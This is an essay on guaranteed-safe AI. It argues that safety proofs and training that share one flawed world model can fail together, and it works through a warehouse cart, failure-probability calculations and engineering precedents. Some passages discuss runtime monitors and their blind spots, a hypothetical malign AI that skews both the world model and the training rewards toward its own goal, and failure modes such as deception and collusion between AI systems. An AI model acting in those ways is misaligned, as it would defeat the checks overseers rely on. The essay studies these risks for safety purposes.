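# Flawed world models as a shared cause of failure in AI verification and training

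## World models, safety proofs and training

A safety proof for an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system will stay within limits people have set, such as never hitting a person or never overloading a power line. The argument starts from a world model, which is a description, written by people or learned from data, that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. The proof establishes that the system is safe in the world the model describes. Whether it is also safe in a real warehouse or on a real road depends on how accurately the model describes that place.

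Training can also depend on a world model. Most AI systems get their behavior from an algorithm that runs many trials and adjusts the system until it scores well. Often a simulator, which is itself a world model, determines what happens in each trial. If the simulator and the safety proof share a mistake, an unsafe system can both score well in training and pass its proof. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two or more safeguards.

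### A cart that has to stop

Suppose a driverless cart is rolling down a warehouse aisle at 2 m/s towards a shelf. Its engineers assume that the brakes slow it at 4 m/s². With speed v and deceleration b, its stopping distance is v²/(2b) = 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m. The controller may take up to 0.05 seconds to react, during which the cart covers another 0.1 m. The engineers therefore adopt the rule that the cart must start full braking once a shelf is 0.6 m away.

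The braking equation, together with the figure of 4 m/s², is the cart's world model. Its ontology, the set of things, properties and categories it uses to describe the world, contains only a cart, obstacles, and their positions, speeds and braking power. The safety specification is a formal statement, in the same terms, of which outcomes are acceptable. Here it requires that the distance between the cart and every obstacle stay above zero. This is a worst-case property, meaning that it must hold in every situation, so a cart that hits one shelf in 10,000 violates it. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a system meets its specification relative to the world model, and with what probability.

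For machines of this kind such proofs exist. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover called KeYmaera to show that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it takes any option other than braking or standing still only while its distance to the obstacle exceeds

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where A is the robot's greatest acceleration and ε its longest reaction time. For a cart at constant speed A is zero, and the formula gives the same 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 m. The proof goes by induction. At the start the distance exceeds v²/(2b). Each round of decision and motion leaves that inequality true, whichever option the controller takes. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, robot and obstacle never touch. The symbols stand for any values, so a single proof covers infinitely many runs, which no program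 of testing could do.

Now suppose the engineers train a policy (the rule, usually learned, by which a system chooses its actions) instead of coding the rule by hand. They train it in a simulator that uses their braking equation, with an algorithm that rewards quick deliveries and penalizes collisions. In the simulator, braking late saves time and incurs no penalty as long as it starts by 0.6 m, so the policy learns to brake there. The verifier checks the policy against the specification and passes it.

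The engineers want the proof as well as the training because training optimizes the average score. This average-case training makes behavior good in typical situations but doesn't bound it in rare ones. Suppose the simulator did include a wet floor in one run out of a thousand, and the policy couldn't tell wet from dry. Suppose also that braking early loses one point per run for the extra time, and a collision loses 100 points. Braking late then loses 100/1,000 = 0.1 points per run on average, a tenth of what braking early loses. Training therefore produces a policy that brakes late, and the cart crashes on every wet floor it meets.

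### The wet floor

After someone mops the aisle, the cart slows at only 1 m/s² on the wet floor, so it needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. It starts braking 0.6 m from the shelf, as it was trained to do and in line with its safety proof, and hits the shelf at about 1.7 m/s.

The proof is valid for any cart that brakes at 4 m/s², and the training algorithm worked correctly, finding the fastest behavior that avoids collisions in the simulator. But both relied on the same wrong braking figure, so they were not independent evidence of safety, though a manager who saw both might reasonably have felt twice as confident.

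Mitsch and colleagues compare three ways to check a robot. Testing runs a real robot in a real environment, while simulation and formal verification both compute the effects of the robot's decisions from a model of its hardware and physics. They write that verification can show that the modeled robot has no faults, but cannot show whether the model is realistic. A simulation that agrees with a proof is therefore weak evidence that the physics they share is correct.

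Training on real wet floors would have kept the policy from sharing the proof's error. A policy that braked at 0.6 m would have hit real shelves, and given enough wet runs and a high enough penalty, the algorithm would have moved the braking point out to about 2.1 m. The proof would still have wrongly implied that braking at 0.6 m was safe on wet floors, but training, as a separate safeguard, would have prevented the collision.

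### Guaranteed safe AI

The proof could also have been the safeguard that held. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, has as a central concern how to arrange that. It introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give quantitative safety guarantees. It argues that tests alone cannot support such guarantees for dangerous systems, because testers can miss serious faults and because conditions in use drift away from test conditions.

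Their Definition 3.1 sets three conditions. The specification must encode the risks that society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative assurance, such as a proof certificate or a bound on a probability, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model must cover all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. The cart's proof fully meets the condition on the verifier but not the one on the world model.

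An appendix to the paper puts this in symbols:

- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because some uncertainty is of a kind to which nobody can attach a single probability.
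- A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1.
- A verifier V computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if V(π, m) falls in a permissible range.

V does not take the real world as an input. The definition also does not restrict where π came from, and Dalrymple and colleagues state that their approach is agnostic about how developers produced the AI system. This is a strength because it lets a verifier handle a system that nobody understands. But it also lets a developer train π inside m, verify π against m, and satisfy the formal definition with both safeguards depending on the same model.

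So a great deal hangs on the quality of m. The paper ranks ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- **Level 0:** There is no explicit model. Assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data and the code.
- **Level 1:** The model is a trained simulator whose workings are opaque.
- **Level 2:** A machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made, for instance in the scientific literature.
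- **Level 3:** The model consists of one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- **Level 4:** The model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- **Level 5:** There is again no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

There are similar scales for specifications and verifiers, and strong guarantees need a verifier at one of the top three of eleven levels. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. The cart's proof is short enough for a person to check, which puts it at the top verifier level. Its braking equation comes from mechanics and looks like Level 4 on the world-model scale, but with b fixed at 4 m/s², it is not a sound abstraction of a building where floors are sometimes wet from mopping.

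A model is a sound over-approximation if, whenever the real world can move from one state to another in one step, the model allows the same step once both states are translated into its terms. The model then allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps for more, so anything safe in the model is also safe in the world.

A sound model of the cart would let the deceleration take any value from 1 to 4 m/s², and the verifier would have to find the rule safe for every value in that range. Stopping distance grows as braking weakens, so the rule must cover the weakest braking, 1 m/s², which means braking at 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 m. Mitsch and colleagues proved a theorem of this form. They multiply the braking power b by a factor that can fall as low as Δ, for example on slippery terrain, and the stopping distance becomes v²/(2bΔ). With Δ = 0.25, the formula gives the cart's 2 m. Training would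 still have produced the policy that brakes at 0.6 m, but a verifier using this model would have rejected it.

The same method works for things much harder to predict than brakes. People are too complicated to model both accurately and intelligibly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model give each person a set of possible behaviors, all of which must pass the verifier. In their proofs for moving obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues let an obstacle travel in any direction at any speed up to a maximum, and change course at any time.

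The new rule's caution makes the cart stop about 1.6 m short of the shelf on a dry floor, and to get within 0.6 m the cart must first slow to about 1 m/s. Because a robot that never moves is perfectly safe, Mitsch and colleagues also proved liveness properties, which show that the robot can still reach its goal. The new rule is also sound only if the range of decelerations it assumes includes the actual one. If the floor freezes and the deceleration drops to 0.5 m/s², the cart needs 4 m to stop, and the new rule fails as the first one did.

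Where no safe range is available, a developer can try to estimate the model's error rate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step (ε no longer denotes a reaction time), a policy that the verifier has passed for n steps deserves a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that lower bound is 37 percent. The calculation requires a trustworthy ε, which engineers do not have if they have never thought about mopping.

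They also propose a runtime monitor, which checks during operation that observations still agree with the world model, and a backup system that takes over if they do not. Mitsch and colleagues derive monitors from their proofs. The monitor compares successive sensor readings and checks whether the verified model could have produced the change. If it could not, the robot stops. On the wet floor, a monitor that tracks the cart's speed would detect the mismatch as soon as the cart slowed at 1 m/s² instead of the 4 m/s² the model predicts. By then the cart is within 0.6 m of the shelf with its brakes fully on, and the backup could only try to stop it. The monitor would help only if the cart had already braked somewhere harmless.

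Guaranteed safe AI has official backing. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a Safeguarded AI programme, in which nine teams work on quantitative guarantees for sectors such as infrastructure and healthcare, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety by design among its research topics, but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct.

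### Learned models and their three uses

Nobody can write equations for everything a household robot might touch, so developers increasingly have a neural network learn the world model from recordings. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a network condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state. The network then uses that state and a candidate action to predict what comes next, which may include rewards and safety costs. The paper distinguishes three uses of these predictions.

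One use is planning, in which the model runs while the system operates and a search procedure compares the predicted results of different actions. A flaw in the model can therefore cause a flaw in behavior within seconds. RoboJEPA, a model from Meta with up to 8 billion parameters, is used this way. A user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to it. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) report in *RoboJEPA* that real robot arms grasped, lifted and placed objects this way. Among the models they compared on object-handling tasks, only those with 2 billion parameters or more kept the gripper closed after a grasp. Smaller models often let it open and drop the object.

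Another use of a world model is to train a policy inside it. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a network on recordings of the video game Minecraft, then improved a policy by trial and error on sequences that the network generated. The policy never interacted with the game during training, but it later obtained diamonds there, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The rewards in the generated sequences were also predictions, so the training had no outside check on an action's consequences or its value. Policies are trained this way partly for safety, because a half-trained robot is often dangerous to run in the real world. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the finished policy can retain the model's biases even when it no longer uses the model. For example, the cart no longer uses its simulator on the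 warehouse floor, but its policy still brakes at 0.6 m.

The remaining use is to evaluate a policy. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a video generator adapted to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show as it carried out a policy. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the policy. The predictions ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. They also revealed dangerous behavior. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand, and the same thing happened when the team rebuilt the scene with real props. The generated episodes last only eight seconds, and in one of them an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another.

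An evaluation of this kind serves the same purpose as the verifier, though it is not a proof, and it has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues write that its value as evidence depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under evaluation. The real trials gave the DeepMind team a check from outside the model. A team that trained and scored a policy in the same learned model would have no such check. An error in that model would also be harder to find than the cart's. An engineer can read the figure of 4 m/s² in a simulator's code and question it, but the equivalent mistake in a learned model may be only that the recordings included no wet floors.

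Some researchers want training and verification to share a model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build a symbolic abstraction from it for use in verification. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that planners, simulators, monitors and safety arguments may each encode a different view of uncertainty and acceptable risk, and that keeping them consistent is getting harder. A single model would remove the inconsistency, but it would also remove disagreements between components that can reveal a mistake in one of them.

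### The glass door

The wet floor was an error in a number, and a range of numbers could cover it. The cart finds obstacles with a laser scanner. If the warehouse installs a glass door across the aisle, the beam will pass through the glass and the model will record open space. The model's ontology includes obstacles and free floor, but no category for a solid object that the scanner cannot detect. Even if an engineer widens the range of decelerations as far as physics permits, the cart will still drive into the door because the model contains no obstacle there.

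Both safeguards fail again. The simulator contains no glass doors, so the policy never learns to stop at one, and the proof covers only obstacles that the model can represent. This failure is also harder to notice than the first. When the cart hits the shelf, its distance to an obstacle falls to zero, which violates the specification. When it hits the door, its distance to every obstacle in the model is still above zero, so the specification holds. A monitor that compares scanner readings with the model would detect no mismatch until the impact. The proofs by Mitsch and colleagues are explicitly limited in a similar way. They require a robot with a limited field of view to be able to stop within the region it can observe, but they make no guarantee about obstacles it cannot see.

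A model that allowed for an invisible obstacle anywhere would be a sound over-approximation, but the cart would never leave its bay. A useful model might allow invisible obstacles only in doorways and have the cart creep through those doorways, but someone would have to think of glass to write it. Training in the real building is a partial remedy. A policy with a camera might come to associate door frames and handles with collisions. A policy with only the laser scanner gets the same reading from a closed glass door as from an open doorway, so at most it can learn to slow down at both. If the world model is learned, the engineer may be unable to tell whether it represents glass doors at all. This is an instance of ontology identification, the problem of finding what in a system's world model corresponds to the things people care about.

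## Why two safeguards can fail together

The cart's engineers used a proof and a training run to check the same braking rule. A well-known plan for more powerful AI systems uses the two methods for different purposes. A proof, or some other worst-case method, ensures only that the system never causes a catastrophe. Average-case training handles everything else, such as making the system helpful, fast and accurate. Training still matters to safety under this plan, because if the proof turns out to be worthless, the only protection against catastrophe is whatever good behavior the system learned in training.

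### A narrow guarantee plus good averages

The plan goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts his formulation, in which developers can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average. Acceptable behavior is a low standard that allows useless answers but rules out irreversible disasters.

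Good average performance is enough when no single decision matters much. *Low stakes alignment* argues that developers can then train a system on the decisions it actually faces instead of trying to anticipate the tricky ones. If the system does badly on a new kind of input, they can collect the data and retrain it, with little harm in the meantime. This works only if AI systems cannot corrupt the training process or seize resources faster than people can retrain them.

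When a single action can be catastrophic, retraining comes too late. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a separate regime of alignment, in which the aim is to avoid the worst failures rather than to do well on average. Christiano hopes the set of failures to avoid can be very narrow. It need only include failures from which nobody could recover, even if they happened in a laboratory, so a system can keep a wide margin around them. This can only succeed if keeping the margin does not make the system's ordinary work much harder and developers have some way to train for it.

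Christiano considers three methods. In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that would trigger a catastrophe, and developers train on whatever it finds. He worries that the search gets harder with each failure found. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the thirtieth takes 34 years, and the world is large enough to contain failures that no search has reached. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also argues that there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Another method is transparency, which means examining a network's internal workings for signs that it would misbehave in other conditions.

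Verification certifies that no input leads to bad behavior, which removes the need to search for such inputs. But proofs about large networks are very hard to produce, and someone has to state what the proof should show. One of Christiano's suggestions is to use a model of the human overseer as the specification. The model could be slow and careful, since the finished system would not need to run it. He accepts that this moves the difficulty into the model of the overseer. It also makes verification depend on the same judgments as training, because the overseer already supplies the reward in many training schemes. Any danger the overseer fails to recognize would then be missing from both the specification and the reward.

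### The shared-cause objection

The objection to counting the proof and the training as two safeguards has five premises.

1. The proof establishes safety only within a world model. This holds for any property that concerns effects in the world. It does not hold for properties of the software alone, such as a limit on the speed a controller may command, which a verifier can check without predicting what happens next.
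2. Training also shapes behavior against some picture of the world. The picture may be a simulator, a set of recordings or the opinions of whoever assigns the rewards. The premise is weakest for a system that learns from real consequences in the place where it will work.
3. The two pictures contain the same error. For that, they normally need a common source.
4. The error hides a danger from both safeguards. Many errors do not. If the cart's engineers had underestimated its brakes, it would only have stopped early. The model has to predict safety where there is harm, in situations that the policy will actually reach.
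5. Nothing outside the model exposes the error in time. Real trials, a runtime monitor or a conversation with the cleaning staff might all do so.

If all five are true, the proof passes and the training looks successful, but the system is unsafe. Few people would dispute that proofs and training each depend on a model of the world. The strength of the argument depends on how often the two share a dangerous error and whether anything else catches it.

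A single simulator, like the cart's, is the plainest common source. One wrong figure enters both safeguards, and correcting it repairs both.

A shared dataset is harder to notice. Two teams could build separate models, one for training and one for verification, with different code and network designs, and still fit both to the same recordings. If nobody recorded a wet floor, both models will probably predict dry-floor braking everywhere, so comparing them would show no disagreement.

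Two teams that collect their own data and never communicate can still rely on the same concepts. If both think of an obstacle as something a laser scanner detects, one will leave glass doors out of its simulator and the other out of its specification.

The last way both safeguards can fail together is if a single AI system writes the verifier's world model and also grades the policy during training. If the system misunderstands something, the error can enter both the model's equations and the rewards. This could be worse than a human blind spot. Christiano distinguishes benign failures, where a system handles a novel situation badly, from malign ones, where it competently pursues a goal nobody intended. A malign AI might get the world model and the rewards wrong in the same direction, because both errors serve its goal.

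In other setups the safeguards are separate, such as when the cart's policy trains on real wet floors or its verifier allows for weaker braking than the simulator does. A typo that is in the specification but not in the simulator would also leave training unaffected. One safeguard can still fail in each of these cases, but that gives little reason to expect the other to fail too.

### What goes wrong when the rates are multiplied

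Suppose the world model has a 0.1 probability of containing a dangerous error. The proof fails if it would pass an unsafe system, training fails if it produces one, and harm occurs only if both fail. If the model is right, the proof fails with probability 0.01, perhaps because of a bug in the verifier, and training fails with probability 0.05. If the model is wrong, each fails with probability 0.5. Suppose also that the two failures are independent within each case.

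The overall failure rates are

proof: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

training: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095.

A manager who multiplies them gets 0.0056, or about one chance in 180 that both fail. The correct calculation multiplies within each case and then adds:

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00045 + 0.025 = 0.0255,

or about one in 39. The manager's figure is too low by a factor of 4.5, and the wrong-model case accounts for 98 percent of the true one.

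Multiplying the two safeguards' failure probabilities underestimates the chance that both fail, because the failure of one is evidence that the world model is wrong. If training fails, the probability that the world model is wrong rises from 0.1 to 0.53, and the probability that the proof also fails rises from 0.059 to 0.27.

Write m for the probability that the model is wrong, p₀ and p₁ for the proof's failure rate when it is right and wrong, and t₀ and t₁ for training's. The true joint rate exceeds the product by

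m(1 − m)(p₁ − p₀)(t₁ − t₀),

which here is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.49 × 0.45 = 0.0198. The gap disappears if nobody has any doubt about the model, or if either safeguard works equally well whether the model is right or wrong.

| Change to the example | Rates multiplied | True joint rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0056 | 0.0255 | 4.5 |
| Model wrong with probability 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.0030 | 3.7 |
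| Model wrong with probability 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 1.4 |
| Proof never fails when the model is right | 0.0048 | 0.0250 | 5.3 |
| Both always fail when the model is wrong | 0.0158 | 0.1005 | 6.4 |
| Training fails at 0.05 in either case | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 1.0 |

A perfect verifier would lower the true rate only from 0.0255 to 0.0250. Making the model ten times as reliable would cut the rate by a factor of more than eight, as would training that the model's error cannot affect. On these numbers, a developer should spend almost none of its safety budget on a better verifier.

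The numbers in the example are invented, and assuming independence within each case may be optimistic. When the model is wrong, the proof and the training may fail in exactly the same situations or in different ones. Depending on the overlap, the joint failure rate in the example could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0505.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) show in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* how widely the combined confidence in two arguments can vary. If each argument deserves 49 percent confidence, together they deserve 74 percent if they are independent, 49 percent if they address exactly the same concerns, and 98 percent if their concerns do not overlap at all. In another example, testing that deserves 95 percent confidence and code analysis that deserves 90 percent combine to give 99.5 percent. But if an assessor is only 90 percent sure that the two are diverse and independent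 enough, the paper's method gives 89.5 percent, which is less than testing deserves alone.

Developers can record a possible error in a shared world model as a defeater, which is a consideration that would undermine a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a method for dealing with defeaters based on how likely each is to hold, how much it would damage confidence and the argument's logic, and how much work it would take to resolve. An error in a shared world model ought to rank near the top of the defeaters because it damages two lines of argument at once.

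### A proved risk of one in a billion

Suppose a verifier returns a bound rather than a plain pass, and the bound on the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a figure as the actual risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for the figure is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

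The verifier supplies only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose the chance of a flaw, P(¬A), is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the proved figure. If the engineers tighten the proved bound to one in a trillion, the total stays at about one in a million. If the chance of a flaw is instead 0.1, as in the example above, the total is one in 10,000.

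One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do, and many flawed papers never reach that point. They also divide the ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate, the model derived from it may be inadequate, or the calculation may be wrong, so that

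P(A) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C),

where T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation. Machine-checked proof is extremely good at raising P(C). This is worth having, since people slip even when lives depend on the result: in the hospital studies they cite, about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involved a dose error. But the proof leaves P(T) and P(M | T) where they were.

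Nearly any correction to a stated risk of one in a billion would raise it, because there is almost no room below, even though an unknown flaw could in general just as easily make the true risk lower than the stated one. A stronger objection is that people can never rule out a flaw entirely, so the formula seems to count against every argument. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument makes it less likely that both are flawed. Successful training could be that second argument for an AI system, if it doesn't rely on the same inadequate model.

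### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming. In this method, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Engineers calculated the reliability of the method by assuming that programs written independently would fail independently.

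*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, which had been cleared of ambiguities through earlier use, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

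Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

The students shared no code, yet about half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and in the early analysis every common fault appeared at both universities. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails at limited precision. Others checked only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' grasp of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. Their experiment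 is therefore good evidence that shared concepts alone can lead people to the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson ran one experiment on one small problem, and they concluded that N-version programming may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Advocates of the method attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. More testing cannot easily restore the assumption of independence. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme reliability levels where engineers most want to rely on it.

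N-version programming has recently regained interest because AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports. Whether those versions fail independently depends on how much AI models' errors overlap.

Later theory explained the 1986 result. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure suggests that the input is hard and that other programs are likely to fail on it too. The chance that two programs fail together is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance, across inputs, between an input's difficulty for one program and its difficulty for the other. The gap in the example of the proof and the training is a covariance of the same form, with a wrong world model in place of a hard input.

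### A proof and a test in one safety case

A British defence standard once suggested backing a safety claim with two separate arguments, or "legs", one based on logical proof and the other on statistical testing. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much confidence the second leg adds. In their model, the proof checks a program against a specification that may be wrong. The tests depend on an oracle, a procedure that judges whether each output is correct, and the oracle may be wrong too. They assume, pessimistically, that any program will pass a proof against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

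Suppose the claim is that the system fails on at most one demand in a thousand, the proof succeeds, and 4,602 tests produce no failures. The claim could still be false. One calculation assumes that the specification is wrong with probability 0.2 and that the proof is infallible if the specification is right. With the same proof and test results, the probability that the claim is false is 0.00022 if the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, but 0.098, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is wrong.

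Real cases should fall between these extremes. In the paper's most encouraging example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045. That is a real gain, but multiplying the doubts would have given 0.014. The gain also depends on a favorable pattern in which the oracle is right 71 percent of the time when the specification is wrong, but only 38 percent of the time when the specification is right. In another example, the oracle is wrong half the time when the specification is wrong and one time in eight when the specification is right. Testing alone then leaves a doubt of 0.074, and adding the proof reduces it only to 0.062.

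Favorable evidence can even lower confidence in a claim. In an extreme case, an assessor starts out 99.6 percent confident in the claim but expects about seven failures in 17,921 tests. When no failures are reported, confidence falls to 67 percent, because an oracle that misses failures would also explain the clean record, and the probability of a faulty oracle rises from 0.6 to 47 percent. A successful proof can have a similar but smaller effect if the specification and the oracle are very likely to be wrong together. Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real experts hold beliefs that produce such results. Still, when a policy never crashes in its simulator, there is similar reason to suspect that the simulator misses failures.

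### A channel that may be perfect

Christiano's plan resembles a safety design used in nuclear engineering. Britain's Sizewell B power station has two systems that can shut down the reactor. One runs on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to believe it is free of faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyzes designs of this kind, in which either channel can bring the system to a safe state.

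Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails when needed, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The whole system then provably fails with probability at most p_A × p_B. The two probabilities can be multiplied because the simple channel is either perfect or imperfect regardless of the emergency, so learning that the complex channel has failed on a hard case doesn't change p_B. The same bound might seem to apply to a learned policy with a safety filter, a simple component that overrides the policy's action when it predicts harm.

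The first obstacle is that a valid proof does not make a channel perfect in the required sense, since the specification behind the proof may be flawed. The second is that nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly. An assessor who sees the complex channel fail in testing may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the safety requirements, and so lose confidence in the simple channel too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues make the same distinction in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* between dependence in the failures themselves and dependence in the assessor's beliefs, and the theorem deals only with the first.

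Littlewood and Rushby trace this second kind of dependence to something that both channels share, such as a mechanism or an interpretation of the requirements. They gather it into a single number C, the probability of a common fault that defeats both channels, and bound the chance of failure by roughly

C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's own estimates. With C at 10⁻⁵, P_A at 10⁻³ and P_B at 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the engineers improve both channels to 10⁻⁴, the product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the bound is still about 10⁻⁵ because C has not moved. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a common-cause probability below 10⁻⁵. For a policy and a filter that use the same world model, C includes the probability that the model is dangerously wrong, and it would take a brave assessor to put that at one in 100,000.

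Two safeguards can fail together when they share a flaw, as happened on an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 with plenty of fuel still in other tanks. The computer that controlled the movement of fuel between tanks was issuing correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. An independent device also monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that device's alarm because it was programmed to let the alarm through only if both fuel computers had failed. The pumping and the backup warning were both disabled by the same mistaken idea of what counts as a healthy fuel computer.

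### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether AI alignment safeguards could fail together. Developers increasingly speak of defense in depth, which means using several imperfect safeguards in the hope that at least one works. If ten safeguards each failed with probability 0.1 and their failures were independent, all ten would fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If they always failed together, that probability would be 0.1, and nine of the ten would add no protection.

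To find out where alignment stands between these extremes, they compare seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers' unwillingness to pay for safety
- extreme or sudden jumps in AI capability
- deception that emerges early in training
- collusion between AI systems
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task spoils behavior broadly
- tasks that are as hard to judge as to perform
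- dangerous generalization from training to new situations.

Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all need few extra resources and fit easily into current practice, but they share almost all of their failure modes. A better pairing is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which adjusts a network's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Each covers most of the other's weaknesses, but both are vulnerable to dangerous generalization. The paper's assessments are judgments rather than measurements, and it describes its analysis as exploratory and its list as incomplete.

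The list does not include mistaken world models. The closest item is a footnote about the risk that a mathematical guarantee of safety may rest on too narrow a formal definition and so permit some catastrophes. The omission matters most for Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. In the comparison, it is one of the two techniques with the fewest failure modes, and the only one of the seven techniques that dangerous generalization does not threaten. But its answers come from a world model, and its designers also suggest using it as a guardrail for other AI systems, so it would probably fare worse if mistaken world models were added as an eighth failure mode. Its main protection against a mistaken model is to weigh many candidate theories instead of trusting one, which works only if an adequate theory is among them.

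## What theorems say when the world model is wrong

Most safety theorems depend on a condition about the world model, such as a limit on its error or a set of hypotheses that includes the truth. If the condition fails, the theorem remains valid but no longer applies to the system, and the calculation looks the same as before. If training relies on the same condition as the proof, training and verification can both fail for the same reason.

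### Small errors over many steps

The simplest of these theorems, from Dalrymple and colleagues, gives a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the confidence a proof deserves when the model may err at each of n steps. If the probability that the model is wrong about the next step is at most ε, however the run has gone so far, then the model is right about all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In those runs, the policy is as safe as it is in the model.

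The warehouse cart makes a decision every 0.05 seconds, so at an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the bound drops to 37 percent in 50 seconds. For 99 percent confidence over an hour, its engineers would need an error rate of about one in seven million per step.

The guarantee depends heavily on the words "however a run has gone so far". Engineers might know only that the model errs at each step in one run out of a thousand, which doesn't tell them whether the errors at different steps fall in the same runs. If the errors all fall in different runs, every run contains an error within a thousand steps, and the guaranteed confidence, 1 − nε, is zero. If they all fall in the same runs, as they might when a floor stays wet all morning, the true figure is 99.9 percent.

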